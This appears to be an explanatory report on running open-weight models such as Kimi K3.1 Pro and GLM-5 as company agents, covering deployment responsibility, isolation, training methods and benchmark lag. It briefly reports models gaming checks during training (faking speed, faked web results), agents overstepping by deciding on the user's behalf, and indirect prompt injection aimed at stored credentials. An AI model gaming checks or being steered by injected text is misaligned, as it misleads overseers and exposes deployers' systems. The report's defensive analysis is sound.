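# Open-weight models as long-running agents in companies: usefulness, responsibility and isolation

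## What an open-weight agent is and who runs each part of it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An agent is a model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. In 2025 and 2026, open-weight models became good enough at long chains of actions for companies to use them as agents for jobs like fixing software faults or handling customer requests. A company that does this is the deployer, and whoever trained the model is the developer. The deployer takes over safety work that the developer of a closed model does itself. It often relies on isolation for much of that work, running the model on dedicated machines and blocking outbound network traffic.

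### Weights, and what comes with them

A language model reads text and produces text, one fragment (a token) at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to compute its output from its input, and training adjusts them. Open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The download page for one of the strongest, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion. Storing them takes 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes if each is compressed to half a byte, so a company may be allowed to run such a model but lack the hardware to do it.

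With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers use the model through an API, which lets their programs send it requests. The developer can then refuse a customer, watch for abuse, or withdraw a faulty version. Publishing the weights gives those powers to whoever runs a copy, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote that framework.) Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, a point the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also stresses. If the developer later fixes a flaw, deployers get the fix only if they install it. But a deployer with its own copy also doesn't have to worry about the developer changing the model without warning.

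People often call these models "open source", mostly wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says that open weights usually come without the training code or data. To count as open source AI, a release must also include the code used to prepare the data and train the model, all the data the developer may legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists OLMo and Pythia among the models that passed when volunteers tried out the definition, and Llama 2 and Mixtral among those that failed. Without the training code and data, a deployer mainly loses the chance to trace where a behaviour came from, including a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

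### One trip round the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, such as "run the command that prints README.md". If the model returns that call, Codex runs the command, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model might next request an edit to the file, then a check of the edit. When it returns a message with no tool call, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

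The harness is the software that does the assembling, running and stopping. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. This discards some details, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that it is hard to know in advance which ones later steps will need. Losing details matters most in long-horizon tasks, which need dozens to thousands of dependent actions before anyone can judge the result.

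The loop does not tie a harness to one model. Codex can send its prompts to any server that accepts the same format. *Open Models have crossed a threshold* (Trivedy and Daugherty, 2026), a post from the agent software company LangChain, presents the switch from a closed model to an open-weight one as a one-line edit in LangChain's own harness.

### Who runs which part

Besides the weights and the harness, an agent needs an inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests; vLLM is a common one. It also needs tools, such as a command line, a web search or a connection to the company's customer database. Most tools need credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let them into other systems. A careful deployer also runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach.

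A company can run an open-weight model on its own premises or elsewhere. Many developers sell access to their open-weight models through their own APIs. Third-party hosts run the same weights on machines that many customers share. Trivedy and Daugherty list Baseten and Fireworks as providers of Z.AI's GLM-5. Single-tenant hosting reserves the machines for one customer, which can rent them from a cloud company or own them.

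| Part | Developer's own API | Shared third-party host | Rented single-tenant machines | Company's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Host | Deployer, on a cloud company's machines | Deployer |
| Inference server | Developer | Host | Deployer or cloud company | Deployer |
| Harness | Deployer, or developer in a managed service | Usually deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Tools | Deployer and outside services | Deployer and outside services | Deployer and outside services | Deployer and outside services |
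| Credentials | Deployer, or developer's vault in a managed service | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Sandbox | Deployer, or developer in a managed service | Usually deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Moving from left to right in the table mainly changes the first two rows. A company that brings the weights in-house gains control over where its prompts are processed, but it was probably already responsible for the tools and credentials, through which an agent does most of any damage it causes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the exception, a managed service in which the customer sets the task, tools and guardrails and the developer runs the agent.

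Anthropic's account of building that service shows why it helps to keep the parts separate. In the first design, the harness, the sandbox and the credentials shared one container (a sealed-off compartment on a server), so code that the model wrote ran beside the access tokens. An attacker could plant instructions in material that the agent reads, which is called agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection, and reach the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault outside the sandbox. A separate program now fetches them and makes the outside call, so neither the model nor the harness ever handles them.

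Safeguards are likewise divided between the model and the system around it. Model-level safeguards are the refusals and cautious behavior that training puts into the weights. Every copy of the weights includes them, but anyone who has a copy can remove them with further training. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account checks that a provider runs on its own machines, so a deployer who downloads the weights does not get them.

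### Where the network connection is

A model file cannot send data to its developer on its own. Together AI's *Function calling and tool use*, written for the hosting company's customers, explains that a model has no access to the internet, a command line or a file system. It can only produce text requesting an action, which other software may or may not carry out. Park and Shih (2026) report in *Open Source AI Is Back* that some companies worried about Chinese models are willing to host DeepSeek's weights themselves but still forbid staff to use the DeepSeek app, because the app stores and processes data in China.

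Whether loading a weights file can run code depends on the file's format. In the safetensors format, which many publishers use, the file holds a short header and raw numbers, and loading it cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that opening a file in the older pickle format can run whatever code an attacker put in it. A safetensors release may still come with separate programs. For example, Moonshot AI's sample instructions for loading Kimi K3.1 Pro turn on an option called "trust_remote_code", which lets the loading software run Python files that the publisher supplies with the weights.

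People often overlook the software that runs a model, but it can make a company's machine contact an outside server even when the model itself has no network connection. The inference server vLLM sends usage data to its developers by default, according to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, and the code documented in *usage_lib* repeats the report every ten minutes. This case is harmless, since the published example contains hardware and configuration details but no prompts, and one setting turns the reports off.

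Tools are the larger opening, since many of them exist to reach other systems. If the harness offers a web search, the model's search terms leave the company. If it offers a command line with network access, the model can output a command that uploads a file, and the harness will run it unless something stops it. A sandbox may not cover every tool. The one in Codex applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin says that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. This is why deployers also control egress, the traffic that leaves a protected environment. They can block it entirely or permit only the destinations on an allowlist, though both approaches have limits.

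### Why success on long tasks can arrive suddenly

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps:

- at *p* = 0.95 the agent finishes about 0.6% of the time;
- at *p* = 0.99, about 37%;
- at *p* = 0.999, about 90%.

If an agent's success rate on each step rose from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps would barely change, but a company giving it 100-step jobs would see it finish nine in ten instead of failing most of them.

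The same formula, solved for length, gives the longest task that an agent completes with a chosen success rate *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so steady progress on individual steps can look like a sudden improvement to someone who looks only at whole tasks.

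Neither assumption holds for real agents. First, an agent can make a mistake and still finish the task. The evaluation group METR read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much more than an older model, which tended to repeat the action that had just failed. An agent that slips on one step in 100, but notices and fixes nine slips out of ten, has an effective error rate of one in 1,000. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though its first-try accuracy hasn't changed.

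Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table assigning numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written-out reasoning, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the earlier conversation, the worse the later answers got. This effect also appeared in bigger models but not in models that reason at length before answering, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from older models to current agents.

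The hardest complication is that tasks differ. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of work that the task would take a human. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR measured a wider gap, a factor of four to six. Ord has since concluded that failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a curve of success against task length cannot show this. A mix of easy and hard tasks, each kind with its own constant failure rate, also produces a curve that flattens at long lengths, because nearly all the successes at those lengths come from the easy kind.

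Zhao reports that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So an agent with a 50% success rate may be closer to one that reliably does half the tasks than to one with an even chance on each. This helps a deployer, which can find out which half, but it also means that retrying failed tasks will rescue fewer of them than if the runs were independent.

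### The usefulness threshold

The usefulness threshold is the point at which an agent finishes enough tasks of a given kind, with little enough spending and checking, that a company gains by using it. As a rough model, suppose a finished task is worth *V*, each attempt costs *C* including the checking, and each failure does damage *L* after the checks have caught what they can. The company gains when the success rate is above (*C* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*).

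Suppose a task is worth $100 and costs $20 to attempt and check. If a failed attempt can be thrown away without harm, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 20%. If each failure costs a further $1,000, it needs a success rate of about 93%. If the task has 100 independent steps and any slip makes it fail, the agent can average one slip in about 63 steps and still reach 20%, but only one in about 1,300 to reach 93%. Ord similarly says that some real work may need 80% success, some 99% and some 99.9999%.

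So there is no single date on which open-weight agents became useful. Trivedy and Daugherty announced in April 2026 that open models had "crossed a threshold", based on 138 tests of basics such as file operations and tool use, where GLM-5 scored close to the closed models. This is decent evidence for short, well-defined chores, though their company sells tools for building agents, but not for tasks where a mistake costs $1,000. Their argument about price applies more widely. By their figures, an application that produces 10 million tokens a day costs about $250 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about $12 on the open-weight MiniMax M2.7, and a lower *C* can make a somewhat weaker model worth using. The benefit depends on how much of *C* is spent on the model. If $15 of the $20 in the example pays a person to check the result, even a free model only lowers the success rate needed to break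 even from 20% to 15%, and where failures cost $1,000 it hardly lowers that rate at all.

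## How open-weight models were trained to carry out long tasks

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the largest open-weight models nearly tripled in size and their context windows grew eightfold. Developers also put more work into training models on whole tasks, in which the model uses tools and is scored on the result. Most of the public evidence comes from developers' technical reports on their own models. These reports are good evidence of what the developers did, but weaker evidence of which parts of it mattered.

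### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and presented it in *Kimi K2* (2025) as a model built for agents. K2 answered without first writing out its reasoning. By November, Moonshot had added K2 Thinking to *Kimi-K2* (2025), the family's download page. That model reasons between tool calls, and Moonshot claimed that it could make 200 to 300 in a row without human help, though this doesn't show how often it succeeds. If the steps were independent, a model would need about 99.8% accuracy on each to have an even chance of completing 300 without an error. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot introduced a lead agent that splits a job into parts and assigns them to subagents working at the same time.

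Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5 in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was out by July, when it was the only open-weight rival in the comparison Moonshot published with its Kimi K3 model. K3's launch post describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip on its own and tested it in simulation (Kimi, 2026). Runs of that length are therefore possible, but Moonshot chose which run to publish, so it may not be typical.

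K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, and its weights followed in November. Kimi describes it as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Further training adjusts the existing parameters without adding more, so K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Context window (tokens) | Storage at half a byte per parameter |
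|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 128,000 | 0.5 TB |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 200,000 | 0.4 TB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1 million | 1.4 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1 million | 1.4 TB |

### Many parameters, few at work

All four are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain hundreds of blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called the router picks the few that process each token. K2's router picks 8 of 384 experts, and K3's picks 16 of 896.

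The computation per token depends mostly on the active parameters, so K3 needs roughly a twenty-seventh of the computation of a model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. This matters for long tasks because an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one job, and training it by trial and error takes many such jobs. The design does not save memory, since the next token may need any of the experts.

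For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot separately tested the effect of the total number of experts. It trained small models that used the same number of experts per token but had different numbers to choose from. To predict text equally accurately, a model with eight times as many experts as it used needed 1.69 times as much training computation as a model with 48 times as many. This is good evidence that a larger choice of experts reduces the computation needed for training, but Moonshot did not measure whether these small models could carry out long tasks.

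### Longer histories at a lower price

An agent's prompt grows with every tool call, and in ordinary attention the model compares each new token with every earlier one. Processing a history ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also keeps numbers for each earlier token in memory (the key-value cache) for as long as the task runs.

codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives figures from which one can work out how much K3's designers had to save. With ordinary attention in all 93 layers, the cache for a single history of a million tokens would take about 4.8 terabytes, more than three times as much as the weights. Compressing each token's entry brings that down to about 112 gigabytes. K3 also does without a growing cache in 69 of the layers, which leaves about 29 gigabytes.

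Those 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, in which each attention head (one of the parallel units that look back over earlier text) keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text gets. When a new token arrives, the head scales down the old entries, removes what it had stored under a similar label, and writes in the new information. A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a million tokens, so the other 24 layers use full attention, which can look up an exact word from far back.

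*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another model that uses this method, includes a rare outside test of it. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to Kimi Delta Attention from an older design of the same type raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Both designs need less computation than full attention, and the test doesn't show how much performance either loses compared with it.

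Z.AI took a different approach in *GLM-5* (2026), adding a small component that picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens so that the model attends only to those. Z.AI estimates that this cuts attention computation on long texts by a third to a half. It also tested lower-compute designs on a small model. When half of the model's layers could attend only to a recent stretch of text, its score on retrieving details from 128,000 tokens fell from 75 to 45, even after retraining. The best of these designs lost about 6 points, while the method Z.AI chose lost 0.35 points on a different small model.

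Z.AI slightly overstates its method by calling it lossless. When it compared two full-size versions on questions about 128,000-token texts, the version with the new method scored higher on one test (86.0 against 79.7) but lower on another (63.0 against 66.3).

A model with a large window doesn't necessarily make good use of it. Z.AI found that accuracy on web research dropped substantially once the history passed about 100,000 tokens. When the harness deleted all but the five most recent tool results, GLM-5's score on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, rose from 55.3% to 62.0%. K3 scored 91.2% on the same test when its harness condensed the history at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when it kept everything up to a million. codepointer takes this as a sign that K3 stays accurate over very long histories. But keeping the longer history didn't improve K3's score over condensing it, at least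 for this kind of work.

Developers have also trained models to keep their earlier reasoning in the history, so that they don't have to repeat it at every step. This makes the models more dependent on the harness. Kimi warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the harness fails to send back all the earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. A deployer who swaps models therefore has to check that the harness suits the new one, even though the swap itself may take only a one-line edit.

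### Invented tools and simulated customers

The web has plenty of finished code and documents, but few step-by-step records of someone calling tools, reading the results and changing course. Moonshot therefore generated such records to train K2. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and created more than 20,000 synthetic ones, for areas such as financial trading and robot control. It then generated thousands of agents with different tools and instructions, and gave each of them tasks with written criteria for success.

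In each practice run, a language model played the user while software simulated the tools. The simulator tracked what each tool call changed, so an early mistake could cause problems later, and it sometimes returned partial failures. Another model judged each run, and only successful runs went into the training data. For coding, where a simulation might be too crude, Moonshot ran commands in real sandboxes.

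Z.AI also kept runs that contained mistakes in GLM-5's training data, but excluded the mistaken steps from what the model learned to imitate. The model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them, which matters more the longer the task is.

### Practice with a checkable result

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. For agent tasks, Z.AI has GLM-5 make several attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and one attempt in four passes, that attempt gets +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing, so developers look for tasks of medium difficulty.

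Reinforcement learning that scores a model on whether it finishes the task is the most direct way to train it for long tasks. It rewards the checking and backtracking that helped the model finish, even if no training example showed them. But it is imprecise, because a single score applies to hundreds of actions, some of them useless.

The training tasks need results that a machine can check, and fixing software bugs suits this well. Z.AI collected reports of real bugs and the code changes that fixed them. It automatically rebuilt each project and identified which tests failed before the fix and passed after it, and which should pass both times. This gave it over 10,000 practice environments in nine programming languages. Moonshot used about 51 million sandboxes to train and evaluate K3, according to codepointer. It ran them as virtual machines because aggressive agents had crashed the lighter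 containers it used before. It also varied the harness between groups of tasks so that K3 wouldn't learn to work in only one.

Some attempts at a long task finish in minutes and others take hours, so expensive chips sit idle if training waits for the slowest. GLM-5's developers use one set of chips to generate attempts continuously while another set updates the model, and they discard attempts that began under a version of the model that is too old. Moonshot instead pauses unfinished attempts, along with their sandboxes, and resumes them in the next round.

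For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot used substantially more computation on this stage and trained the model jointly across what it describes as hundreds of domains. The model improved in every one.

A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the work. K3's training penalised known tricks on programming tasks, such as saving earlier answers to make code look fast, and gave no reward for web pages with faked results. Training for long tasks can have side effects even when the checks work. Kimi warns that because K3's training emphasised long, hard tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request. Kimi advises deployers to write explicit limits into the model's instructions.

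### Learning from other models

Distillation means training one model (the student) with the help of another (the teacher), which is often stronger. In the simplest kind, the student learns to reproduce text that the teacher wrote. Moonshot did this for K2, using its earlier K1.5 model and in-house specialist models to write candidate answers, which people or other models then filtered.

The teacher's examples cover only situations that the teacher gets into, so a student that learns by copying them may make a mistake at step 20 of a long task and end up in a situation that none of them cover. Both GLM-5 and K3 therefore went through on-policy distillation, in which the student makes its own attempt and the teacher rates each token of it. In *GLM-5*, the rating is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a 50% chance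 and the student gives it 10%, the rating is ln 5, or about 1.6, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token. This gives the student feedback on every token of a long run instead of one score at the end.

In these cases, the developers used their own models as teachers. Z.AI used earlier versions of GLM-5 to restore skills that had weakened as training moved on to other subjects. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then distilled them into a single model.

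Z.AI chose mathematics and science training questions that its previous model usually failed but that competitors' stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This filters out impossible or faulty questions, and the model being trained doesn't have to copy the stronger models' answers.

### What the largest models need to run

K3's developers trained it to tolerate weights rounded to four bits, according to Kimi's model card. K3 and K3.1 Pro still take up 1.4 terabytes each at that precision, too much for a common server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. A volunteer project, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, fits K3 on one such server by rounding the experts' weights to about 2.5 bits, which leaves room for a context of about 700,000 tokens. K3's developers did not train it for rounding that coarse, so a company would need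 to test the compressed version on its own tasks.

The machines must at least have enough memory to hold the model, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (the chips that run the model) with fast links between them, because spreading the experts over many chips makes serving more efficient. Few companies own such a cluster, so most that want K3.1 Pro on dedicated machines will probably have to rent them.

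Smaller models need much less memory. The 120-billion-parameter model that Salesforce adapted for its own use takes about 120 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

### Which ingredient did the work

Moonshot reports an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold for K3 over K2, which *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes to the architecture, data and training recipe together. The combined figure doesn't show how much each contributed. It measures the reduction in computation needed to predict text equally well, not how well the model completes long tasks.

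The technical reports establish that a combination of methods produced a capable agent. To find out which method mattered most, a developer would have to retrain the full model with one left out, at enormous cost. Developers mostly run their controlled tests on small models with short measurements, as in Moonshot's test of different numbers of experts.

K3 and K3.1 Pro make a better comparison than most pairs of models because they share the same architecture and initial training. Kimi reports that K3 scored 55.95% on its internal test of long coding tasks and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. If the test is sound, the later training must have caused the gain. But that training combined more computation, better environments and more domains, and any of these could have produced the gain.

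*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the training process much more fully. K2-Horizon is a set of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and is unrelated to Kimi K2. Besides the weights, the institute published 380 intermediate versions, the initial training data, the training logs, and code that can regenerate the later data. Outsiders can therefore check at which stage a skill or fault appeared.

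The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. Its training went through these stages:

- The model first learned to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of text, in stretches of about 8,000 tokens.
- It then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens while its developers extended the context window from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. They added records of agents at work from the start of this stage, instead of saving them for the end.
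- Separate copies went through reinforcement learning in five areas: search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions while admitting ignorance.
- The developers merged the five copies by combining their weights, which took minutes. Tests of the merged model exposed gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar harnesses, and a last round of training on examples targeted those.

The last two stages took 13.3 days of running time. Long-task training made the smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a short corrective stage that used the models' own loops as examples of what to avoid.

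The institute also trained two mid-sized models on the same data. One uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, and the other, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 4 billion of its 36 billion. The second matched the first or came within a few points of it on every test. This supports mixture-of-experts designs more strongly than Moonshot's small-scale result does, because these are finished models and the tests include agent tasks. However, the second model has new attention components that the first lacks, so the number of active parameters isn't the only difference.

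### A company trains a model for its own tools

A company that has a model's weights can train it further itself. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, did this with Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3-Super-120B. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turned its existing agent specifications into practice tasks. A specification lists an agent's tools, instructions and rules for routing requests. Software expanded each specification into simulated conversations with customers of different temperaments, so the training needed no real customer data.

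A smaller language model simulated the customer, imitated the tools where no real system was available, and scored the result. The reward was the share of the customer's questions that the agent resolved. An answer that depended on customer data counted only if a successful tool call supported it, and an agent that made the same call twice in a row received no reward. The training ran on five servers, which many large companies could afford.

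The resulting model, Koa, completed 87% of the 97 simulated business tasks in Salesforce's test, compared with 79% for the model it started from and 91% for GPT-5.5. Koa's improvement amounts to about seven tasks, so part of it could be luck. Koa improved a lot in field service and store management but did not improve in customer service.

Chen and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the model first on public and synthetic tasks from several industries, then on tasks built from Salesforce's own specifications, using the same method for both. After the second stage, the model filled in tool calls correctly more often on human-labelled examples. They attribute the gain to the match between the second set of tasks and Salesforce's tools. That is plausible, but the model had also received more training by then. A stricter test would train another copy for the same extra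 amount on the general tasks.

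## What benchmark measurements show about their usefulness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. On most benchmarks, the best open-weight models of 2026 score about as well as the best closed models did two to eight months earlier, and on a few tests of agents they match the best current closed models. The gap tends to be larger on tests that the open-weight models' developers could not have seen and on tasks that would take a person many hours.

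### How many months behind

Researchers measure the lag as the time since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

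Of those 93 days, 64 had passed when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the other 29 passed afterwards. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. A company that installs a model and keeps it for a year should therefore expect a lag much longer than any of these figures by the end of the year.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it measured the lag as the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

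The rule for "not significantly better" is lenient. Epoch refitted its index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose by two months, to six. Two estimates that disagree by about two months may therefore differ only in the rule they use.

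The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates models using item response theory, a method from school testing. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve that same task about 91% of the time.

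CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each of 35 AI models a single ability score, fitted to results on 15 benchmarks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scores level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. A single score only roughly describes a model's ability across all tasks. When CAISI fitted hacking tasks separately, GLM-5.2 came out level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February 2026.

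An earlier CAISI assessment put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading models. Two of its nine benchmarks used private tasks. Across benchmarks generally, open-weight models in 2026 have trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Faulty hosting may explain some of the difference between private and public results. Testers with private questions often use outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and those hosts sometimes run a model slightly incorrectly.

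*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on short and long cyberattack tasks. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

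| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General mix | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General mix, including private tests | 8 months |
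| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |

The estimates in the table cover different models, months and tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to and don't show a steady catch-up from eight months to two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's average lag for 2023 to 2025 was about three months, shorter than the one for early 2026.

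The lag is also hard to interpret in months, because closed models improve faster in some periods than in others. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind and said this was fewer than before, "but the months are denser now". It is more useful for a deployer to know what the older closed model could do. If GPT-5.2 was good enough for a job in December 2025, GLM-5.2 is worth trying on it, however much closed models have improved since.

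### Tests of agents at work

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a realistic job, then tests the result. On version 4.0, Kimi reports 65.7% for its K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers choose which results to publish, but an outside check, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, also puts K3.1 Pro ahead of OpenAI's model. It ranks K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

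K3.1 Pro's two scores differ by 1.5 points, twice the gap between it and Opus 5.5 in Moonshot's figures, so the order of the top models means little. It is still impressive that an open-weight model has tied with the leading closed models on a current test of agent work, and an independent firm has confirmed the tie.

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3 led AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated workflows across business programs, with a score of 53%. The model still failed a large part of the test, so its top rank doesn't show that a company could leave such workflows to it.

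LangChain's 138 tests, the basis for its claim about a threshold, were much easier. Trivedy and Daugherty divided them into seven categories, such as file operations, memory and summarisation. The strongest closed model, Opus 4.6, passed 100 and GLM-5 passed 94, while the weakest closed model, GPT-5.4, passed 91. MiniMax M2.7 passed 85. With 138 tests, a difference of six could easily be luck. (The success rates printed beside these counts are about four points lower than the counts imply, though they give the same order.)

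GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 differed more in some categories than in their total scores. Both passed every test of file operations and retrieval, but Opus 4.6 did better on memory (67% against 44%) and summarisation (100% against 60%). GLM-5 did better in conversation (38% against 5%), which offset much of that lead. Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest models of its time, so its 5% may be due more to the settings than to the model. LangChain used each provider's default level of reasoning, which for Claude meant no extended reasoning.

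The tests show that by April 2026, open-weight models could call tools and handle files reliably enough to work in an agent harness.

### Tests that developers have not seen

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then score well by recalling answers it couldn't have worked out. Developers can also inflate scores without contamination, by training heavily on the kinds of tasks in well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed models, and says its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

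CAISI wrote PortBench and has never published it, which guards against leaks. The agent receives a command-line program in one programming language and must rebuild it in another, and hidden tests check the new version. CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8, a gap of 19 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of bug fixes from well-known software projects, the two models scored 75.3% and 87.1%, a gap of about 12 points.

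That comparison is weaker evidence of inflated scores than it looks, because the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap between scores when they are close to 100%. Comparing the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) roughly corrects for this. Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests.

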